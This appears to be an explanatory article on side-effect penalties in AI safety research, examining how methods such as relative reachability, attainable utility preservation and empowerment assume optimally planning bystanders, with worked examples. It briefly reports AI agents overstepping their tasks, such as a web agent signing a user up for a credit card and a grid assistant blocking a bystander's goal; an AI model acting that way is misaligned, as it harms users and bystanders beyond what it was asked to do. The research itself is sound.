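# Assuming optimal planners when estimating what bystanders could still achieve

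## What does a side-effect penalty measure when people share the environment?

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change that an AI system makes to its surroundings that its task did not require. A side-effect penalty is a deduction for such changes from the system's reward, the score it is trained to maximise. One family of penalties measures how much less able someone is to reach various goals than they would have been without the change. Calculating this requires an assumption about how that person plans, and designers often assume perfect planning.

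Even simple household machines can cause side effects. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house, and another in South Korea that mistook a sleeping woman's hair for dust and caught it. Both machines were doing their job, perhaps as well as their information allowed, but nobody had thought to forbid these side effects. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports on a more ambitious kind of machine, the humanoid robots that a San Francisco company offers as house cleaners. Software agents have the same problem. In an example from *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024), a web agent asked to book a flight also signs the user up for a credit card because the card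 helps to get a better deal.

Forbidding a specific harm works when there is only one to prevent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. A designer who thinks of the vase can subtract points for knocking it over. But the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and the list of possible harms is open-ended. Damaging anything the designer leaves off the list doesn't lower the reward, so the robot may wreck it for even a tiny gain on the task.

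Testing catches only some side effects. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that products end up in homes unlike those where they were tested (the hair problem surfaced only once the vacuum cleaner reached Asia), and that people differ in what they mind. Designers usually patch the reward after something goes wrong, which fixes the harms somebody has already seen or foreseen. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) compares this difficulty to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged.

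Researchers looked for a penalty that needs no list of harms. The crudest one deducts points for any distance between the current state of the world and its starting state. Amodei and colleagues call this very naive, since the agent would then resist every change, including changes that other people make. Distance also depends on how one describes the world, since a spinning fan can be described as either constant or constantly changing. And it doesn't reflect whether anyone minds the change. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, describes a home with several people and robots in which one robot finishes its task still holding the screwdriver. The physical change is very small, but it matters a good deal to anyone who needs a screwdriver. An alternative is therefore to measure change by what bystanders can still do. A bystander is a person or other agent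 who shares the environment with the AI but did not set its task.

### States, policies and values

The measurement uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards. A state is how things are at a given moment, for example with the mugs in the right-hand cupboard, the kettle empty and the door shut. An action is something an agent can do in a state, such as opening a cupboard. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, such as "try the left cupboard first, and if the mugs aren't there, try the right".

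The value of a state under a policy is the total reward an agent can expect from following that policy from that state onwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. Suppose getting a mug is worth 1 and every step takes off a tenth of what remains. Somebody who walks straight to the right-hand cupboard gets there in three steps, for a value of 0.9³, or about 0.73. Somebody with the same kitchen and goal but the left-first policy needs six steps, for a value of about 0.53.

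Optimal value, written V*, is the value under the best possible policy. Here it is 0.73, if there is no quicker way to a mug. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* computes V* by taking the best action in every state, so V* doesn't allow for any wrong turns. Both 0.73 and 0.53 are attainable values. An attainable value is how well an agent could do at a goal from a given state, under some assumption about how it plans.

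### The general formula

Write V(s, g) for the attainable value of goal g from state s. The penalty then has this form, with the sum Σ running over possible goals:

total reward = r − β × Σ w(g) × max(0, V(baseline, g) − V(after, g))

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives a general form that covers several published penalties. The agent receives the task reward, r, minus a side-effect penalty weighted by β. If an agent crossing a room can avoid a vase by taking slightly longer, the penalty for breaking the vase should be large enough to make the detour worthwhile. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty. A ban on all irreversible actions would rule out the omelette regardless of its reward.

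A side-effect penalty measures change against a baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty includes changes the agent didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy sushi restaurant in which a customer eats a dish when it reaches the end of a conveyor belt. With the starting state as baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the agent lets the customer eat, but it can have an incentive to undo its own work. Suppose its job is to rescue a vase from the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent can collect its reward for the rescue and then reduce its penalty by putting the vase back.

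Comparing with a world in which the agent skipped only its latest action removes that incentive, but the penalty can then miss delayed harm. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, a robot opens the front door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot shuts the door behind it. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the default outcome, so the robot gains nothing by shutting the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer to compare with a world in which the agent did nothing from the start. Amodei and colleagues note that even "nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box.

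The expression max(0, …) counts losses but not gains. Suppose a robot tidies a kitchen, and the next person to come in will want tea with probability 0.8 and to bake with probability 0.2. The tidying moves the mugs from three steps away to six, and the baking tray from six steps away to three. The value for tea falls from 0.73 to 0.53, and the value for baking rises by the same amount. Before multiplying by β, the penalty is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.16. If gains could cancel losses, it would be 0.12, and the robot could make up for hindering the tea drinker by helping the baker. Some penalties use the absolute difference, which also penalizes gains and gives 0.20.

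*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) uses the same deduction, apart from a constant, with the starting state as baseline. When its agent finishes, it receives, for each possible value function, the smaller of the final state's value and the starting state's value. That amount equals the starting value minus any loss.

The penalty sums over goals, each with a weight w(g), because the AI seldom knows what the next person will want. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a robot chef in a shared dormitory kitchen, which should leave some milk in case others need it later. If the robot considered only one guessed goal, it could guess wrong and save milk for a student who wanted the oven. Klassen and colleagues suggest setting each weight to the probability that the next agent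 to act will have that goal. They also allow the weights to express how important it is that people stay free to pursue a goal, even one that nobody expects them to choose.

In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues give every possible goal state the same weight. An agent that breaks the vase rules out every future task that involves it, including putting flowers in it. This method replaces listing harms with the easier problem of listing goals, but equal weights mean that arrangements of the room nobody would ever want count as much as the ones people use daily. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes a related argument that an agent that will learn its true objective only after a delay should keep a wide range of plausible objectives achievable in the meantime.

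### Whose value, and under which policy?

The penalty now depends on V, which can't be determined from the kitchen alone. How well "somebody" could get a mug from the current state depends partly on who that person or robot is. For example, a mug on the top shelf is within reach of a tall robot but not a small child. In the 2020 method of Krakovna and colleagues, the AI itself would carry out the future tasks. Klassen and colleagues instead count a goal as achievable for a bystander only if the bystander's own actions can reach it.

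V depends on the policy a person follows as well as on who the person is. Suppose the robot packs the cupboard so tightly that a mug comes out only if the pans are removed in a certain order. An ideal planner finds that order at once, but somebody late for work tries two pans and gives up. Whether the robot has harmed the goal of having tea depends on which of these people V describes.

The second sort of person has what economists call bounded rationality, meaning that they make decisions under limits of time, memory, attention and computing ability. Herbert Simon introduced the term as part of a proposal to replace the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes that agent as having complete information about the available options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the means to solve the often very complex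 problem of picking the best one. Using V* for a bystander assumes the bystander is much like this agent, with its computing power though not necessarily the selfishness of economic man.

The entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) includes limits of knowledge under bounded rationality as well. AI research has a separate term, partial observability, for settings that impose such limits because an agent sees only part of the state it acts in. Limits on knowledge and limits on calculation can occur separately. A chess player sees the whole board but may still miss the best move, while a card player may calculate flawlessly and lose to a face-down card.

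V depends on what people know, because people act on what they have seen. If the robot moves the mugs while nobody is looking, the next person goes to the old cupboard, and how long the search takes depends on what that person believes as well as on where the mugs are. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) compute a person's value from both the state and the history of what the person has observed, because under partial observability the state alone does not determine it. A penalty that leaves out this history in effect treats people as if they already knew where the mugs were.

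A designer who uses V* with full knowledge of the state assumes that each person knows the full state and plans optimally. V* is therefore at least as high as the value under the person's own policy. Because the penalty depends on differences in value, any overestimate cancels out if it is the same at the baseline and after the robot has acted. The penalty becomes inaccurate when the robot's action changes V* and the value under the person's own policy by different amounts.

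The robot may then protect options that only an ideal planner could use. For example, suppose a perfect planner could build a working doorbell from a drawer of odd screws and dead remote controls. Throwing the contents out lowers V* for the goal of having a doorbell, so the robot is penalized for doing it. The robot may therefore leave the drawer alone, or do its own task worse, even though no resident would ever have built the doorbell.

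The robot may also make the opposite error and overlook the loss of an easy route. Somebody has taped a note beside the boiler with the steps for restarting it, and the robot clears the note away as litter. The boiler works as before. An ideal planner who knows everything relevant can restart it without the note, so V* does not change and the robot incurs no penalty. But the resident, who relied on the note, can't restart the boiler and has no heating. Raising β would not help the resident, because the penalty for removing the note would still be zero. It would also make the robot guard the drawer even more carefully.

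## Which penalties assume that bystanders plan optimally?

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers published three penalties that use optimal value to measure lost options: relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and the future-task reward. All three use the AI's own optimal value and include no bystander in their formulas, so a designer who relies on them to protect people is using the AI as a proxy for everyone else. Later methods include other agents in the calculation and make quite different assumptions about how those agents plan.

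### The AI's own best plan

For relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues compare how easily the AI could reach each possible state of the world from the current state and from the baseline. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x, y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

Here N is the number of steps a policy takes to get from x to y, E averages over chance events, and γ is the discount factor (0.9 per step in the kitchen example). The penalty is the average drop in reachability over all states, with gains counting as zero.

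In one test grid, the AI has to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box down traps it in a corner. If the AI pushes the box right, it can push it back later but will end up on the other side of the box. The AI can't restore the exact starting arrangement after either push, so a penalty for losing that one arrangement is equally high for both. Relative reachability penalizes the push into the corner more, because it puts every state with the box elsewhere out of reach.

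The "max over policies" assumes an optimal planner. If γ is 1, R is the highest probability of ever reaching the state under any policy. The AI then incurs no penalty for turning a three-step route into a three-hundred-step one, provided the longer route is certain to work. A lower γ makes the penalty account for the extra steps, but only on the best remaining route, however hard that route is to find.

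Attainable utility preservation replaces the states with a set of arbitrary reward functions, called auxiliary rewards. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use n auxiliary rewards and give the AI this total reward for taking action a in state s:

R(s, a) − (λ / n) × Σ |Q*ᵢ(s, a) − Q*ᵢ(s, nothing)|

Q*ᵢ(s, a) is what the AI could earn on auxiliary reward i if it took action a now and acted optimally afterwards, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Turner and colleagues state that they neither assume nor model another agent. They want the AI to stay able to do its true task well, so that designers who find a mistake in the reward can still correct it. The AI's own optimal value is a sensible measure for that purpose, but it is a doubtful measure of what other people can still do.

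They tested the penalty on SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the AI earns points for creating or removing certain cells and can wreck green patterns as it does so. On one task, an AI trained with the penalty caused 39% as many side effects as one trained without it, and earned 111% as much reward. On another, the penalty removed only about a quarter of the side effects. Nobody else acts on these grids, and a side effect is any change to the green cells. The AI also relies on a neural network's estimate of Q* after a million steps of training, so in practice the penalty reflects a fairly good planner rather than a perfect one. But there is no reason for the network's mistakes to resemble a person's.

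Turner and colleagues were surprised that a single auxiliary reward was enough for these results. They suspect that a change that lowers optimal value for one goal usually lowers it for many others. If so, such a change may often also lower what imperfect planners can achieve, and the penalty would protect them by luck. Settling this would require an experiment that includes another agent.

The future-task reward, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a bonus for what the AI could still do next:

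bonus(s) = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × V*ᵢ(s), where V*ᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and V*ᵢ(s) is the optimal value of that task from state s. Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the optimal policy needs to reach the task's goal. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise, since Krakovna and colleagues treat 1 − γ as the chance that the current task stops at any step.

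To include a baseline, they imagine two optimal planners heading for the same goal, one from the current state and one from the baseline state, and give the bonus only once both have arrived. If the AI moves the mugs farther away, the planner in the current state arrives later and the bonus shrinks. The AI gains nothing by moving them closer, because the planner in the baseline state still takes as long as before. In a world without chance events, this version gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

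If every possible state counts as a goal, the robot is penalized for destroying the note beside the boiler, because states with the note on the wall become unreachable. But it would get a similar penalty for destroying any other scrap of paper. The formula gives the note no extra weight for being the resident's only way to restart the heating.

More recent work has changed other parts of attainable utility preservation. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts the penalty to an AI that sees only part of the state by averaging each auxiliary utility over the AI's beliefs about the state. This accounts for the AI's ignorance but not a bystander's. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the Q-values with any scoring function the designer chooses, and adjusts λ during operation to guarantee a limit on the rate of violations. The definition then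 no longer includes optimal planning, but a designer who wants a realistic planner still has to supply one.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) criticises relative reachability and attainable utility preservation because both measure what the AI's actions rule out from the AI's perspective, rather than what humans can do. This is true of both formulas, but the criticism covers two separate problems.

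### Having the AI's abilities and having its plans

Using the AI's optimal value for a bystander assumes that the bystander plans optimally and has the AI's abilities, such as its reach, strength and access to rooms. In the 2022 conference version of *Be Considerate*, Alamdari and colleagues tested how the assumption about abilities fails in a simulated kitchen, where one agent prepares food before another uses the kitchen. They compared an agent that considers the next agent's values with one that, in the style of the future-task reward, imagines doing the next agent's task itself.

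In the salt test, a tall agent has to put the salt back for a shorter agent to use next. If the tall agent imagines itself as the next user, it may put the salt on the top shelf, and the shorter agent then needs an extra step to get it. If it considers the shorter agent's values, it puts the salt where the shorter agent can get it without delay, which takes the tall agent no extra effort.

The outcome is worse in the peanut test, where cleaning the kitchen after cooking with peanuts takes one step and disinfecting it takes two. The agent has no allergy, so when it imagines itself as the next user, it only cleans, and an allergic successor can't cook at all. When it considers the allergic agent's values, it disinfects. The two methods produce the same behavior in a salad test where both agents have the same abilities.

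These tests account for the bystander's physical limits but still assume that the bystander plans optimally. Suppose a tall robot can get the salt from the high shelf in three steps, and a short resident can get it in six by fetching a stool. The resident's optimal value is lower than the robot's, but it still assumes that the resident finds the salt. If the resident searches only the lower shelves and eats the soup without salt, the value under the resident's own policy is 0, so a robot that uses the optimal value underestimates the harm.

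Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, keep both assumptions and apply them to somebody who is actually present. Their AI invents several random reward functions and learns from its own experience how much it could earn on each. It uses this update, where r is the random reward and s′ the next state:

Q(s, a) ← max[Q(s, a), r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

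The estimate can rise but never fall. In a world without chance events, it rises towards V*, the value of the best plan, but chance events would make it keep the luckiest result so far, which is even more optimistic. To account for another agent, the AI applies its own Q-functions to that agent's position and calculates how much better or worse the position becomes if the AI acts than if it does nothing.

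Tong and colleagues tried this on grids modelled on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a vat to save a child inside. The AI gets 1 point for reaching a goal, loses 0.01 per step, and gets no points for rescues. In all four grids with a trapped person, it rescued that person in over 99% of the final training episodes. In the simplest grid without a trapped person, it left 99% of the vats intact. An older method, Empathy DQN, which uses the AI's actual task to evaluate the other agent's position, did poorly when the rescue required a detour.

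The AI learns that vats are bad by stepping into one during training and getting stuck. An AI that could climb out would presumably learn that vats are harmless and leave the child there, which is the high-shelf problem with higher stakes. The experiment can't reveal an error in assuming that bystanders plan optimally, because someone stuck in a vat can't get out, however well they plan.

### Letting the other agent have its own values

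The reward in *Be Considerate* doesn't require the other agent to plan optimally. Alamdari and colleagues start from a set of possible value functions, each of which gives the value of every state to some agent with some goal. P(V) is the probability of value function V. While the AI is working, its reward is α₁ × r, where r is the ordinary task reward. At the step where it finishes, in state s′, its reward is

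α₁ × r + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

The caring coefficients α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the AI gives to its own task and to everyone else, and it ignores either one if its coefficient is 0. V can describe a person who plans suboptimally, such as someone who always takes the long way round or gives up a search after two cupboards. With no discounting and matching weights, the simplest future-task reward is the special case in which every V is the AI's own optimal value. V depends only on the state, so it leaves out what people have seen. Klassen and colleagues include this in a later extension to partial observability.

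What the AI protects therefore depends on the value functions the designer chooses. In one test, six agents enter a grid from different places, and each wants to play with a doll. Alamdari and colleagues used each agent's optimal value function. An AI that maximised the average value left the doll near the majority. An AI that maximised the worst-off agent's value placed the doll to minimise the farthest agent's distance from it, and an AI that counted only losses left the doll where it was. The future-task method left it at the AI's own door. All of these methods assumed that every agent would walk straight to the doll.

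Their larger test environment, Craft World, is a grid where agents collect wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory, make a box and leave. When the agents act one after the other, the learning agent leaves with the key if α₂ is 0. With a small positive α₂, it returns the key before leaving. As α₂ rises further, it also carries extra materials to the factory for its successor, and eventually does more work than it saves its successor. In the preprint, both agents learn their policies by Q-learning, which approximates the optimal policy through trial and error. In the conference version, the successor follows a fixed policy designed to optimise its own reward. In both versions, the values that the AI considers are those of a nearly optimal planner.

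In the version where both agents act at once, Alamdari and colleagues instead wrote the other agent's policy by hand. That agent tries to get the key, the hammer and the wood, in that order of priority, then goes to the factory. If it has everything except the key and the key is missing, it goes to a storage spot near the exit and waits. The AI's reward includes a share, α₂, of the rewards the other agent receives along the way.

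If the AI leaves with the key, it scores −24 and the other agent scores −123, which includes −100 for never finishing. If the AI returns the key, it takes one extra step and scores −25, and the other agent scores −33. Returning the key lowers the AI's score by 1 and raises the other agent's by 90, so the AI returns it when α₂ exceeds 1/90. If α₂ exceeds 1, the AI lets the other agent use the key first, so the AI scores −33 and the other agent scores −25.

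These results show how little sacrifice consideration can require, and that the method works with a policy that wasn't derived as optimal. They don't show that using the hand-written policy made a difference. There is only one key, so taking it away would also hurt an optimal planner, and a penalty based on V* would discourage it too. To separate the two, a test would need a change that leaves a good plan available but makes the hand-written rule fail.

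Alamdari and colleagues also have a variant that preserves skills instead of values. They define a skill by the states where an agent can begin it, the policy the agent then follows and the condition for stopping. In their example, five agents need a key to collect packages, and not all of them can enter every room. With α₂ at 1, the AI left the key in the nearest room, which two of the five could enter. At 5 it chose a room open to four of them, and at 25 it walked to the common area. This variant comes closer to protecting a route that somebody uses, because a skill's policy need not be optimal.

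The formula allows for realistic people, but the designer still has to know which skills or values they have. Alamdari and colleagues say in the preprint that they have not tried to work out how to acquire, represent or compute with a realistic distribution over value functions, though they mention watching the environment, simulation and crowdsourcing as possible sources. In the conference version, they add that an inaccurate distribution could make the AI's behaviour harmful. In most of their experiments, the AI is certain of the other agent's value function.

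### Empowerment

Another way to avoid listing goals is to measure how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed such a measure, called empowerment, in 2005. It is the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions and the states that follow, or how many bits one can learn about the actions from the results. If a person can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes, their empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If every action leads to the same outcome, it is 0. Researchers have mostly used empowerment as an objective for AI assistants to maximise, but a fall in a bystander's empowerment can also serve as a penalty.

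"Largest possible" means a maximum over all the ways the person might act. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) explains that the policy at this maximum is used to score the state, not to model what the human will do. V* assumes an optimal plan for reaching a goal, whereas this policy usually chooses at random. But the maximum still scores the state as if the person got the most out of every available action.

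A wall of 1,000 lockers has one keypad, and each three-digit code opens a different locker. A person with one try has about 10 bits of empowerment, because each code has a different result. They have the same empowerment even if they have forgotten which code opens the locker with their coat in it.

Empowerment also counts influence that nobody wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare two ways a robot could set up the same environment for a person who has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. In the first, the person has a board of seven working switches, but the robot blocks every goal. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. In the second, the switches don't work, but the person can reach any of the four goals. That gives only 13 possible histories (which goal and at which step, or none at all), or about 3.7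 bits. Empowerment is therefore higher in the first setup, even though the person can't achieve anything they might want there.

Heitzig and Potham likewise object that empowerment does not account for goals or bounded rationality, and they base their own metric on a model of how people behave.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, used a form of empowerment to measure harm to bystanders. In their test suite, Disempower-Grid, an AI assistant helps a user on a 5-by-5 grid that the user shares with a bystander. The user and the bystander each earn a point for reaching a goal, then get a new goal, and the assistant moves boxes that can block their way. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability, and counted how often the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

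An assistant that could only push neighbouring boxes disempowered the bystander in 43% of layouts when it maximised the user's empowerment, and in 49% when it inferred and served the user's goal. An assistant that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps disempowered the bystander in 27% of layouts when maximising empowerment and 96% when serving the inferred goal. In some layouts, the push-only assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on that goal for the rest of the episode.

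The bystander in these grids follows A*, a search algorithm that finds shortest paths. But Yang and colleagues don't assume that it plans this way when they estimate its empowerment, nor do they take a maximum. For each possible first action, they let all the agents move at random for the rest of a three-step horizon and record where the bystander ends up. They then calculate how much they can learn about that position from the first action.

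The 27–96% range therefore shows how often bystanders' short-range influence fell, not how often they lost a goal. An obstacle four steps away has no effect on the estimate until the bystander gets closer. The estimate still seems to track something useful. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, then tested it on 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander. Bystander empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander earned more points and the user earned fewer.

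The assumption about planning may also have changed how the assistant behaved. The empowerment-maximising assistant calculates the user's empowerment as if the bystander moved at random. Yang and colleagues suggest that it seldom froze the bystander because this calculation already allowed for the bystander's movements, whereas the goal-inferring assistant treated them as noise to remove.

### How common the assumption is

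Side-effect penalties usually assume optimal bystanders in the calculations researchers have run, but they don't have to. Relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and the future-task reward all use optimal value, though they involve an assumption about bystanders only when someone applies them on a bystander's behalf. Alamdari and colleagues' general formula accepts any policy for other agents, but they mostly used optimal or nearly optimal ones. Empowerment involves a related assumption about influence rather than plans, which Disempower-Grid does not make.

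| Method | Whose value | How that agent plans | What that agent knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | The AI's | Optimally | The full state |
| Attainable utility preservation | The AI's | Optimally, with a trained network as an approximation | The full state by definition; a 25-by-25 window in SafeLife |
| Calibrated successor (2026) | Depends on the scoring function | Designer's choice | Designer's choice |
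| Future-task reward | The AI's | Optimally | The full state |
| Considerate self-imagination | The AI's, from the other agent's position | By the best plan the AI has found | The full state |
| Considerate reward, general formula | Any agent's | By any policy | Value depends on the state alone, not on what the agent has seen |
| Considerate reward, Craft World in turn | The next agent's | Nearly optimally | The full state |
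| Considerate reward, Craft World at once | The other agent's | By a hand-written rule | Where the tools are and whether the key is available |
| Empowerment | The person's influence, with no goal | By whichever way of acting has the most influence | Makes no difference |
| Disempower-Grid estimate | The bystander's influence, with no goal | At random, for three steps | Makes no difference |

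## How can every goal stay reachable while people lose the routes they use?

A goal stays reachable as long as one route to it remains, even if the people who want to reach it would never find that route.

### Two ways to a clinic

Suppose a patient has to walk to a clinic. Arriving is worth 100, minus 1 for every minute the walk takes. A signposted corridor takes 10 minutes, so it is worth 90. An unmarked shortcut takes 4 minutes, so getting through it is worth 96, but it has 10 junctions. A real person picks the right door at each junction with probability 0.8, and one wrong door makes the attempt worth 0.

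An ideal planner takes the shortcut and gets 96. A real person has a 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107 chance of picking all ten doors correctly, so the shortcut is worth about 0.107 × 96 ≈ 10 to them. They take the corridor instead and get 90.

A delivery robot now has to leave a pallet either in the corridor or at the entrance to the shortcut.

| | Value to an ideal planner | Value to a real person |
|---|---|---|
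| Both routes open | 96 | 90 |
| Shortcut blocked | 90 (loss of 6) | 90 (no loss) |
| Corridor blocked | 96 (no loss) | about 10 (loss of about 80) |

With a penalty based on optimal value, the robot loses points for blocking the shortcut but not for blocking the corridor. If the two places suit its task equally well, it leaves the pallet in the corridor, even though blocking the corridor is worse.

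The penalty protects the wrong route even for people who rarely make a mistake at a junction. The shortcut is the better choice only for someone who gets each junction right more than 99.4% of the time, because the tenth power of that probability, times 96, must exceed 90. Anyone less reliable is better off taking the corridor. Someone who is right 95% of the time at each junction loses about 33 when the corridor is blocked, while someone who is right 99% of the time loses only about 3.

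Counting a failed attempt as 0 also makes the harm look larger. If people who took a wrong door still reached the clinic after an hour of wandering, a failed attempt would be worth 40. A real person would then lose about 44 instead of 80 when the corridor was blocked, though the ranking would still be wrong.

The patient in this example knows their own limits. An overconfident patient might try the shortcut every time and get about 10 on average. If the robot blocks the shortcut, this patient has to use the corridor and gets 90. The robot is still penalized for a loss of 6, even though the patient gains about 80.

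### When the error cancels

The planning shortfall, S, is V* − Vᵖ, where Vᵖ is the value under the person's own policy. It is never negative. Let "before" stand for the baseline and "after" for the state that the AI's action produces. Then

loss in V* = V*(before) − V*(after)

loss in Vᵖ = Vᵖ(before) − Vᵖ(after)

Subtracting the second line from the first and regrouping the terms gives

loss in V* − loss in Vᵖ = S(before) − S(after)

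The left side is the error a designer makes by using the ideal planner's loss in place of the person's. It equals the shortfall before the action minus the shortfall after it.

In the clinic example, the shortfall is 6 while both routes are open. Blocking the shortcut leaves both the ideal planner and the real person using the corridor, so the shortfall falls to 0 and the penalty is too high by 6. Blocking the corridor raises the shortfall to about 86, so the penalty is too low by about 80.

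If a person falls short of an optimal planner by the same amount before and after the robot acts, the shortfall cancels when the penalty measures the change. Suppose a patient always forgets the referral letter and loses 3 minutes going back for it, whichever route they take. If the robot's pallet adds 5 minutes to every route, it delays both the patient and an optimal planner by 5 minutes. The penalty can be right even when people plan badly, so a list of people's mistakes isn't by itself an argument against using optimal value.

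The error comes only from actions that make planning harder or easier. Taking down the signs in the corridor makes it harder, as does any other change that leaves people without knowledge an ideal planner has. Putting up signs makes it easier, so the robot could make up for blocking the corridor by signposting the shortcut. A real person would then get 96 instead of 90. But the optimal value is 96 with or without the signs, so this penalty gives the robot no incentive to put them up.

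Assuming an optimal planner can misstate the size of people's losses and still rank them correctly. Suppose a person always achieves three quarters of the optimal value. The shortfall is a quarter of the optimal value, so it changes whenever the optimal value does and doesn't cancel when the loss is calculated. But the person's loss is always three quarters of the ideal planner's loss. The penalty is therefore too high by the same proportion for every action, and the designer can correct it by lowering β, the weight of the penalty. No choice of β corrects the clinic example, because there the ideal planner's losses rank the two actions in the opposite order from the person's.

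The identity also limits the size of the error. If the shortfall never exceeds some number e, then S(before) and S(after) both lie between 0 and e, so they differ by at most e. Counting losses but not gains doesn't enlarge the error, and neither does averaging over goals with weights that add up to 1. The error in the AI's reward is therefore at most β × e. When the AI compares two actions, S(before) is the same for both, so only the shortfalls after them matter. If the person loses over e more from one action than from the other, the penalty ranks the two correctly.

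For this guarantee to hold, e has to cover every state the AI might bring about. A designer who watched patients in the undisturbed building would find them getting 90 where 96 was possible, and might conclude that an ideal planner approximated them well enough. The shortfall of 86 appears only after the robot has blocked the corridor. Any measurement of how far people fall short has the same limitation if it is made only in surroundings they know well.

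### Losing a goal and losing a route

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen et al., AAAI 2022) defines the loss of a goal and the loss of a route separately. It uses symbolic planning, a branch of AI that describes the world as a set of true or false facts, such as "the truck is at the factory". An action requires certain facts to be true and then makes some facts true and others false. There are no chance events. The AI carries out a plan to reach its goal, and then another agent tries to reach its own.

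A goal side effect occurs when an agent could have reached a goal through some sequence of its own actions before the AI carried out its plan, but no such sequence exists afterwards.

A policy side effect occurs when an agent could have reached a goal by following a particular policy before the AI's plan, but that policy no longer reaches the goal afterwards. Another policy might still reach the goal.

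Both definitions require that bystanders reach states by their own actions, and Yang and colleagues explain why this matters. If an assistant takes over more and more of what happens in a shared space, a state may stay reachable only because the assistant or some outside force can bring it about. A measure of which states are reachable by any means would not change, even though the bystander's own actions no longer lead to that state.

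Every goal side effect implies a policy side effect, because following a policy produces one particular sequence of actions. If no sequence reaches the goal, every policy that used to reach it now fails. The reverse doesn't hold, because one sequence can fail while another still works, as when the robot blocks the corridor but leaves the shortcut open.

The shortfall identity leads to the same result. Let a goal be worth 1 to an agent that reaches it, at any speed, and 0 otherwise. Both definitions start from a case where the policy reaches the goal, so V* and Vᵖ are both 1 and the shortfall is 0. If the policy then fails while the goal stays reachable, V* stays at 1, Vᵖ falls to 0, and the shortfall rises to 1. An AI that counts only goal side effects counts no loss, although the bystander has lost the goal's full value.

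The goal measure can only underestimate the loss here, because every policy in the setup worked to begin with. Overprotection arises with goals that a bystander had no working policy for, such as building a doorbell from a drawer of odd parts. Throwing the parts away is a goal side effect for every resident physically able to assemble them, even though no resident had a policy for building a doorbell.

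To compare plans, Klassen and colleagues give the AI a list of weighted goals that others may pursue. A plan's goal score is the total weight of the goals it puts out of reach, and a goal-preserving plan has the lowest possible goal score. The policy score and policy-preserving plans work the same way, but with a list of pairs that each contain a goal and a policy for reaching it.

### The truck, the beaver and the raccoon

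The paper's main example is the Canadian wildlife domain, a grid that a robot truck shares with a beaver and a raccoon. All three move one cell at a time and can't go through walls or each other. The truck has to get to a factory and leaves oil on every cell it touches, and the animals can't enter an oily cell. The beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. Each of these three goals comes with one policy, the path the animal would take to get there.

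If the truck drives straight to the factory, the oil cuts the animals off from all three goals. With every weight set to 1, this route has a goal score of 3 and a policy score of 3.

The truck can also clean up to three cells after driving over them. In one plan, it cleans cells so that the beaver can still reach the tree and the raccoon can still reach the fountain. Only the wood is out of reach, so the goal score is 1. But the raccoon has to reach the fountain by a path other than its own, so the policy score is 2, counting the beaver's lost path to the wood and the raccoon's lost path to the fountain.

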